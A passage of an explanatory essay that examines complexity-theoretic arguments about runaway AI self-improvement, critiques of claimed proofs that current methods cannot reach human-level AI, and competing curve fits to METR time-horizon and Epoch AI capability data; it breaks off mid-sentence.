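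A proof that AI design takes polynomial time would also not tell us whether to expect a runaway. Complexity theorists generally call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows polynomially, so they count n² as easy. In the model above with fixed computing power, a runaway requires m to be below 1. Requirements that grow as I^0.5 and I² are both polynomial, but the first produces a finite-time singularity and the second produces linear growth.

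*Why AI may not foom* suggests thinking about the missing measurement by describing each possible improvement with two numbers, the factor by which it raises performance and the intellectual work it requires. Suppose every improvement raises performance by 10%. If each takes 10% more work than the last, the AI's extra ability exactly offsets the extra work, and improvements arrive at a steady pace. If each takes 21% more work, which corresponds to m = 2, they arrive more and more slowly and growth is linear. If each takes only 5% more work, they arrive faster and faster.

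Ignoring duplicated effort, the returns to research that Eth and Davidson estimated equal 1/m. Naam's N² case (m = 2) therefore corresponds to returns of 0.5, the bottom of their range for fixed hardware. The top of the range, 2, corresponds to m = 0.5, which would produce a runaway. The estimates are therefore compatible with both Naam's assumption and a runaway.

### Walsh's limits and Yampolskiy's replies

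The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six reasons in 2016 to doubt a technological singularity. He accepted that AI might surpass people but argued that this needn't lead to runaway growth. Yampolskiy (2017) quotes and answers each reason in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

Walsh argues from computability that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The standard example is determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve such problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. The reply is convincing because people can't solve undecidable problems in general either, and they have still improved AI.

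Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers or other new machines would avoid most limits of this kind. A quantum computer can't decide an undecidable problem, and nobody has found a way for one to solve NP-hard problems quickly.

Walsh's point about diminishing returns is more relevant to growth. He argued that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass some limit. Gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, for example, never add up to more than 1. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. He is right, but this sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. If each improvement took the same time, progress would be unlimited but extremely slow. We can't tell from either series which kind of gains AI research produces.

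Even if a ceiling exists, it may be far away. If capability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling 1,000 times today's level, its growth rate falls by only about 10% as capability rises a hundredfold. Ord points out that an exponential or even a hyperbola could describe progress well over an enormous range before the ceiling mattered.

Walsh also argued that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Bostrom, by contrast, argued that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). How much that speed would help depends again on how much work design takes. Being able to do a million times more work multiplies the attainable level by 1,000 if the work needed to design level I grows as I², but adds only about 14 levels if it grows as e^I.

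Walsh objected that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. He considered this one of his strongest arguments, though it has little to do with complexity. Yampolskiy replies that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but he concedes that this objection is probably the strongest of the six. Naam avoids it in his follow-up model by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research.

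### How much do proofs about self-improving programs show?

Yampolskiy's 2015 paper collects more formal obstacles. One is a result by Matt Mahoney about a program that writes a better program, which writes a better one still. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of its shortest possible description. The original program and the number n are enough to describe the program in generation n, because running the original for n generations produces it. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million generations the latest program contains only about 20 bits more information than the first.

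This result limits information but not performance. The rules of Go fit on a page, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used them to become far stronger than any human player by practising against itself. The result also applies only to a process that takes in nothing from outside, so it doesn't cover an AI that runs experiments or gathers data.

Yampolskiy also suggests that creating self-improving software is probably NP-complete, meaning it belongs to NP and is as hard as any problem in the class. His evidence is that some much simpler problems, such as how best to divide thinking time between several tasks, are NP-complete. But NP-completeness concerns finding the best division in the worst case, and a system that divided its time reasonably well could still make progress.

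He also worries that a system may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Today's AI research is a partial counterexample, since developers keep improving neural networks they only partly understand.

In both papers, Yampolskiy leaves open whether self-improvement can run away, though he leans towards thinking it can. He accepts that it has limits but thinks we are probably very far from them, so even a process that eventually stopped would produce what looks to us like superintelligence.

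### Hardness limits people too

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues more broadly that computationally hard problems are common enough in ordinary life to limit any AI. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one and applies to every algorithm, however clever its inventor. His examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability, and packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. He thinks people could also build further barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers already do.

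Adams is right that no AI could do everything. But exact solvers handle many large cases of the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability, and he names no hard problem that an AI would have to solve to improve. His point about definitions also weakens Naam's argument, because if intelligence has no technical definition, no theorem can establish how hard it is to design. Adams says he has no finished theory connecting hardness to AI safety. He wants people who propose extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry, to base them on something as rigorous as complexity theory.

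*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who argues that if P and NP differ, the limit applies to all digital computers and plausibly to human brains too. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would need only imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not fast solutions to every NP problem. A proof that P equals NP might speed up a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

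### Gwern's reconstruction

Critics who appeal to complexity often leave out the steps between a hard problem and a weak AI. Gwern fills them in:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
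5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, so do all of them together.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI will have only small long-term effects.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. Against the first, he argues that there are many ways around worst-case hardness. One of the tasks he lists as hard is training deep neural networks, which developers do routinely by settling for good parameters instead of the best ones. People can also change a task to suit the machine. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but painted lines or barcodes on the floor solve the problem.

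Against the third premise, he argues that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster. This objection works well for polynomial problems but fails for those that really do take 2^n steps, because even a large speed-up only slightly increases the size of the problems that can be solved.

Gwern's other reply is that a capable agent can obtain more resources. He thinks Naam's follow-up post depends on the assumption that the AI always has the same amount of computation. We could restate the claim that each unit of computation adds less intelligence as the claim that each doubling of intelligence takes more units, and then ask whether the AI can get them. An AI on a single computer might not be able to, but one with access to a technology company's data centres could try. Again, this reply works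 only if the computation needed grows polynomially.

The fourth and fifth premises concern rewards. Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects in competition. A racehorse can win by a fraction of a second, and small advantages also accumulate over repeated contests. In 2016, the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in each game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

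He sees the same pattern in animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem 11 times as clever as a mouse, so extra neurons appear to bring diminishing returns. Humans still used their extra neurons to reshape the planet and reach the Moon.

AI also has advantages that don't depend on solving harder problems. A human Go champion needs more than 15 years of training, but copying a trained program takes almost no time. Even if no AI ever became more capable than a person, billions of copies could transform society.

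These objections are strong arguments against the claim that AI will have only small effects. They are much weaker evidence that self-improvement will accelerate, because an AI could change the world while improving at a steady or falling rate. Gwern makes this point when he rejects Naam's test of "escape velocity". Neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the term "singularity", required intelligence to grow without limit. Gwern thinks it matters only that intelligence stops well above the human level. Even the I² case in Naam's chart levels off at four times the research ability of the entity that started the process.

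### Is search the real obstacle?

The complexity theorist who debated Gwern online thought the essay underestimated how much computational hardness could limit self-improvement. Proving theorems, finding bugs in code and scheduling flights to earn an airline the most money all seem hard in practice as well as in theory, and the first two are part of AI research. Designing intelligent systems might be similarly hard, in which case even a very intelligent AI could be bad at it. In the critic's example, people take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, and the AI then needs 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with far more computing power.

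*10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite view, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on how capable AI can become. A commenter proposed a compromise, arguing that good planning and neural networks can narrow a search, but even an intelligent designer eventually has to try possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows extremely fast. The author replied that human engineers designed engines and computer processors without trying every combination, although evolution had failed to produce either in billions of years of trial and error. He considered this weak evidence that other design problems would also be manageable.

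The processor example gives some support to both sides. Engineers found ways around the explosion of possible designs, but they needed ever more research to keep improving processors at the same pace. The theorist's 100-year figure is likewise a guess about how much work the next improvement will take. If it were right, computational hardness would slow self-improvement drastically but not make it impossible.

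## Has it been proved that current methods cannot reach human-level AI?

No one has proved that current methods cannot reach human-level AI. Two papers claim to prove mathematically that today's methods face a hard limit, one on learning from human data and the other on how much a language model can compute. Each starts from a sound theorem, but neither theorem covers the problem that AI developers have to solve.

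### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy that looks like a mind but isn't one.

They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b. Of all the possible behaviours B, a smaller set B_s counts as human-like in situation s. The engineer's task, which the researchers call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than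 a given limit K, for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 1,000 and d is 1, the program has to succeed only 1.1% of the time. The method can also fail on most runs, as long as its chance of producing such a program meets a similarly low standard.

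Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. Their theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't determine how much computing power any particular AI system would need.

### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in this problem pairs a string x with an answer y, which is either 0 or 1. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold: either some efficient program of length k or less predicts y perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.

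A perfect program can exist and still be extremely hard to find. Suppose the task is to predict y from x, where y is one bit of the encrypted version of x. A short program that contains the secret key predicts y every time, but to anyone without the key, the values of y look random.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
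2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K equal to k.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no efficient method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

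### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. The engineer wanted a method that learns from human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to examples that may have nothing to do with people, such as encrypted strings. A method could fail on those examples and still learn human behaviour well.

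The proof works only if the method must learn from any source of examples that an efficient program could generate. In that case, it shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program can produce. Guerzhoy points out that this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning.

The same proof would rule out things that computers already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, every step is unchanged, and it follows that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks have learned to do this since 2012. The argument would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones.

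Van Rooij has stressed that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary examples, because an efficient program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this rules out too little. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a layered structure, but the proof also allows answers scrambled by a cryptographic function and gibberish that no person would write.

The limit on program length creates another gap between the theorem and practice. In step 4, beating chance shows that a perfect program exists, but only because the method can't return a program longer than k. A longer program might beat chance even when no short one does. The theorem therefore requires a method that succeeds even when K is barely large enough, whereas a developer can train a model much larger than the shortest program that would work.

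Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because the engineer they imagine has perfect data and can use any method. Guerzhoy answers that these assumptions make the problem easier, but that requiring the method to learn from any source may make it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that building a mind one capacity at a time can't help, because assembling the pieces would mean solving an intractable problem. That argument depends on the same theorem, so it has the same gap.

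### Do existing systems fail the test?

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that existing AI systems don't meet even the low standard of beating chance by a small margin. Language models appear to meet it on text, if the situation is a passage someone wrote and the behaviour is the next token. A random guess from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is right less than once in 10,000 tries, whereas Chinchilla typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

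This is evidence against the inference about real systems, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how performance changes as situations get longer and requires success on every source of examples.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to seem human-like in loose tests but fail rigorous ones. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. Rigorous tests have exposed many differences between AI systems and people, but those differences could also come from limited data or poor training. If any good result means that the test was too easy, no test could count against their conclusion.

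### Could someone repair the proof?

Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Without one, nobody can prove that a hard problem is equivalent to learning that behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that the proof is beyond repair, or that machine learning can reach human-level AI.

A proof would also have to show that no inductive bias makes human behaviour learnable. An inductive bias is a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, but the right bias can make a particular problem much easier to learn, as the bias of convolutional networks did for images.

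Another possible repair is to argue that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so data on human behaviour might contain parts that no method could learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They use pen and paper, and if the training data include the written steps, the algorithm may be easier to learn. If the data leave out the steps or the secret key, learning may be impossible, but we would learn little about human intelligence from that, because another person couldn't predict the encrypted message without the key either.

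### What a transformer can do in one pass

The other claim concerns the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer produces each token by sending all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel, but the layers have to run one after another. Longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive steps in one pass stays the same however long the problem is.

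Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as they get longer. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list describes n swaps of two cups. A person can find the ball by updating its position after each swap, which takes n steps. A model that has to answer immediately can't do this if there are more swaps than layers, so it needs a shortcut that combines many swaps at once.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside a complexity class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Complexity theorists generally expect the cup problem to be outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can solve the problem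 in one pass for lists of every length, regardless of its training.

### Writing out the steps

A model can get around this limit by writing down its intermediate steps. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can write the ball's position after the first swap, read that position, and work out the next. A list of n swaps then takes n short steps, one per pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing intermediate steps helps a transformer. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result, a transformer that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

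The proofs show how to build such a transformer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one position at a time. The transformer writes a token for each step, recording the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Each step is simple enough for one pass, in which the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the current position, looks up the last symbol written there and writes the next token.

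This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek's reasoning model could add far longer lists of numbers than the version that answered at once.

These theorems describe idealised transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis, the precision of the model's arithmetic increases slowly with the length of the text, and the model needs room to store every step. The proofs also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them or that a real model would carry out every step correctly.

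### Must language models fail on complex tasks?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim that language models can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. They calculate that a model does about N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. One of the Llama models does about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the question is easy or hard.

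Sikka and Sikka combine this with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

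This argument applies only to a single pass, but a model makes a new pass for every token. At about 6.4 billion operations per token, the same Llama model would do at least 64 trillion operations while writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A model that can keep writing has no fixed limit on its total computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it can use the extra passes to solve any problem in P, including problems that take n³ or n¹⁰ steps.

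The conclusion doesn't follow even for a single pass, because n and N measure different things. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. If n is 100, that is a million multiplications. But the two matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million. This removes the stated reason why a model couldn't get the answer right in one pass, though it doesn't show that a model would.

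Two of their other examples also overstate the work required:

- **Counting strings.** Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n takes a very long time, because there are n^k of them. Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't work out how many there are either, but that only requires calculating n^k.
- **Checking a tour.** They say that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10^17 routes, unless the checker uses shortcuts such as precomputed bounds. An exact method from 1962 reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities and needs only about 420 million steps.

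Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models briefly. They don't believe longer reasoning overcomes the limit, but they leave a rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each reasoning step has the same limit and may require more computation than the limit allows. This reason doesn't apply to problems in P, where Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that the model can divide the work into small enough steps.

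Their other reason, that models can't write enough tokens, is correct for some tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, too many to list within the million-token limit that Sikka and Sikka give for leading models. A person would also struggle to write them all out. But an agent can write a short program that prints the moves and run it on an ordinary computer. Sikka and Sikka mention agents in their theorem but count only the computation inside the language model. They accept that systems combining several models or other tools can do more.

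### What the results of 2026 change

METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. AI systems have also made progress in mathematics. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, refers to recent advances in proofs that AI systems created or helped create.

These results count against the claim that the performance of current systems "cannot scale up", which van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem. The results don't show that the systems think like people, because METR measures whether an AI completes a task, not whether it behaves as a person would. But completing the task is what matters for predicting what work AI can do. A proof about human-like behaviour wouldn't rule out an AI system that could match people at most work while remaining very unlike them.

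The results are also hard to reconcile with Sikka and Sikka's conclusions about agents. Long software tasks and proofs usually take many steps that depend on earlier ones. Models can spread these steps over many tokens, and agents can run programs to do some of the work and check the results. Sikka and Sikka are right that checking can be harder than solving, for example when confirming that a route is the shortest possible. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find.

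None of this contradicts the theorems. A model that solves many long tasks hasn't shown that it can learn from every possible source of examples, or that it can follow a list of swaps of any length in one pass. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning, as van Rooij and colleagues formally define it, could also learn to predict encrypted messages and would break modern cryptography, which AI systems haven't done. Computational Complexity says we now have most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. That is possible because the problems people want solved usually have structure that a learning method can use, while cryptographers design ciphers to have none.

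## Do the data show a slowdown, a steady trend or an acceleration?

No theorem limits how far current methods can go, so the best evidence about a slowdown is the record of progress. On tasks that a computer can check, progress sped up around 2024 and had not slowed by late 2026. We can't infer from this how long the faster pace will last, because measurements from the early part of an S-curve contain almost no information about its ceiling.

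### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

If y follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, its percentage growth rate is:

k·(1 − y/K)

Here k is the initial growth rate. When the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only a tenth below k. The table follows a time horizon that initially doubles every seven months. The last column shows how far the horizon has fallen below the exponential it would have followed without a ceiling.

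| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time at that point | Shortfall below the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 1% |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 10% |
| 25% | 9.3 months | 25% |
| 50% | 14 months | 50% |
| 90% | 70 months | 90% |

METR's estimates are too noisy to show the early shortfalls. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. The error was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even with a twofold error, a single estimate can't show a ceiling until the curve is about halfway to it.

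Estimates of the ceiling are even more sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 hours, and three models released seven months apart have horizons of 2.70, 5.26 and 10.0 hours. A logistic curve through those three points gives the right ceiling. If the last reading is 5% too low, the curve gives a ceiling of about 34 hours, and if it is 10% too low, about 20 hours. If the reading is 5% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling, because the horizon appears to be growing faster than exponentially.

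Measuring more models reduces the error, but slowly. If the errors were independent, the average of ten estimates would still have a standard error of about 12%, larger than the shortfall at a tenth of the ceiling. In practice the errors are partly shared because every model attempts the same tasks. METR says this makes comparisons between models a bit more precise than the individual estimates.

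### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues nevertheless fitted a sigmoid to METR's data in February 2026, using the 15 models that had been the best available when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve is:

h = γ · σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ parameters set the steepness and timing. In the best fit, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

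The inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, so we can estimate the ceiling that the fit implies. The leading models on either side of the inflection date were OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates for both at the time, which were between one and a half and two hours. The fitted ceiling must therefore have been between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation. They treat a model's capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers have added since late 2024:

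h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. When b and r are both sigmoids, the fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning became the main source of progress, so the two S-curves together looked like one exponential.

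The researchers compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. The errors must be in squared minutes, because no horizon in the data was longer than a few hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two components, both sigmoid | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 512 |
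| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 |

The sigmoid's typical error is thus about 5 minutes and the exponential's about 18.

### A theorem about products of S-curves

To support the two-component model, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and α, which is at least 2, is the gap between inflection points. Before time zero, f grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point it stays between ¼ and 1, so progress has stopped. In between, it is roughly:

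f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate in this middle period is k − x/α, so it falls by about one each time a technology passes its inflection point. With three technologies, the rate starts at 3, then falls to 2, 1 and finally 0.

The theorem therefore predicts that growth slows throughout the middle period, even while later technologies are still improving, but METR's doubling times got shorter over that period. The mismatch arises because the theorem simplifies the two-component model by leaving out the "1 +", so every technology contributes exponential growth from the start, even before it is invented. With the "1 +" restored, a technology contributes almost nothing until it takes off, and then multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Growth can then stay steady as long as new technologies keep arriving.

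Whether they will keep arriving is the main question for a forecaster, and Ge and colleagues say that only someone who knows the field can answer it.

### Errors in minutes or errors in proportion?

The sigmoid's much lower error comes largely from how the researchers measured error. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model.

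If a curve puts GPT-2's two-second horizon at 20 seconds, ten times too long, the miss of 0.3 minutes adds 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. If the curve also misses GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10%, that adds about 188, or roughly 2,000 times as much. On the logarithmic scale, the tenfold miss adds nearly 600 times as much as the 10% miss. The last few models therefore largely determine a fit in minutes, and the first several years of data hardly affect it.

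The exponential's mean squared error of 340 over 15 models corresponds to a total squared error of about 5,100. A single miss of 71 minutes on the newest model could account for all of that total.

There are other reasons to give the comparison little weight. METR fitted its curve to minimise proportional errors, while Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, so scoring both in minutes favours the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has a third parameter, and with a high enough ceiling it can reproduce any exponential over the range of the data, so it can't do worse on that test. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair because the fitting methods differ, and that they scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

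The bottom row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. A product of two exponentials could have matched METR's curve with its reasoning term set close to zero, but its error was more than eight times that of METR's curve. The researchers had fitted the product to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks rather than to the horizons, so its larger error can't be evidence against exponential growth.

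### What the next models did

Later measurements have ruled out the single sigmoid. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released after the analysis departed from the forecast.

Part of the gap comes from METR's change of test suite, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about five and a half hours. That is still less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6, though the lower end of that model's confidence interval, 5 hours, is just below the adjusted ceiling. The estimate for Mythos Preview is about three times the adjusted ceiling.

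METR's slower exponential also fell short. It doubles every 196 days, so starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on the new suite, it gives about 7 hours six months later, when Opus 4.6 came out. METR's trend from 2023 doubles every 131 days and gives about 9 hours. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes both figures.

The two-component model is harder to refute because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flattens. The readings for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were above both forecasts, which shows that the two-component forecast was too low, but they came too early to test the predicted plateau. After that date, METR's suite could no longer measure the leading models reliably, so testing the plateau requires other measures.

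The paper later became a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Position* (2026) turns the question in the original title into a statement, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still says that the inflection point has already passed and that the aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. It now also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

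That call is reasonable, and Ge and colleagues were right that a good fit to an exponential doesn't prove that growth will stay exponential. Their own estimate of a ceiling is uncertain for the same reason.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A stricter test is to hide the later data, fit a curve to what remains and see how well it predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures:

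- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to an early stretch of data, starting with at least four or five models. They scored each curve on how well it predicted later models, then added one more model to the early data and repeated the process. Before looking at the results, they chose predictions up to six months ahead as the main test.

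The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Two others allowed the slope to change, either at a date fitted to the data or between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a slight bend to a hyperbola.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. If horizons doubled every ten months at the slower rate, they would double every three to five months at the faster one. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways, such as counting only each company's main releases.

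The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

This evidence is much stronger than a comparison of curves on the data used to fit them, but it has gaps. None of the eight curves levels off, so the test could not have favored a plateau. A pair of lines could have shown a slowdown if the second had been flatter than the first, but it was steeper. The people who proposed separating reasoning models had already seen scores jump, so the test was not entirely blind. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted almost as well as the best one, which is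 why Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate.

"Reasoning" is also an imprecise name for the cause. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer and to do much more reinforcement learning, and the test can't separate the effects of these changes.

The biggest reservation is that the three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers in these fields, which makes the skills easy to train by reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Because the three measures test similar skills, their results are also not independent confirmations of an acceleration.

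Epoch AI and Ge et al. agree that reasoning drove the recent gains, but they disagree about whether its contribution is a new linear trend or the steep part of another S-curve. The two are hard to tell apart from the middle of an S-curve, because that part is nearly straight.

### Claims of super-exponential growth

Some forecasters think the rate of growth is itself rising. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

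Super-exponential growth would produce shrinking doubling times, but so would a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one, if we average over periods that straddle the change. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so fast.

A faster exponential is hard to distinguish from continuing acceleration at first. Suppose one time horizon doubles every four months, while another starts the same way but takes 10% less time for each doubling than for the one before. After a year, the first has grown 8-fold and the second about 10-fold, a difference well within METR's usual error. After two years, the first has grown 64-fold and the second about 415-fold, and the second reaches infinity after 40 months.

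*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI comes to automate AI research, included a super-exponential curve for the 80% time horizon that reached four hours at the end of 2025. A reader of *tdko's Shortform* took GPT-5's 25 minutes in August of that year as strong evidence against the curve. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes, so the forecast was nearly six times too high at the end of the year. But Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the first half of 2026, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). That was only a few months later than forecast, so the large miss in 2025 was a poor guide to the next result, as with the sigmoid.

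*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines growth as super-exponential, or "jolting", if the third derivative of capability C is positive, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. But ordinary exponential growth also meets this definition, because the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³·e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. Even t³, which grows more slowly than any exponential, has a positive third derivative.

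A second measure in the same paper works better:

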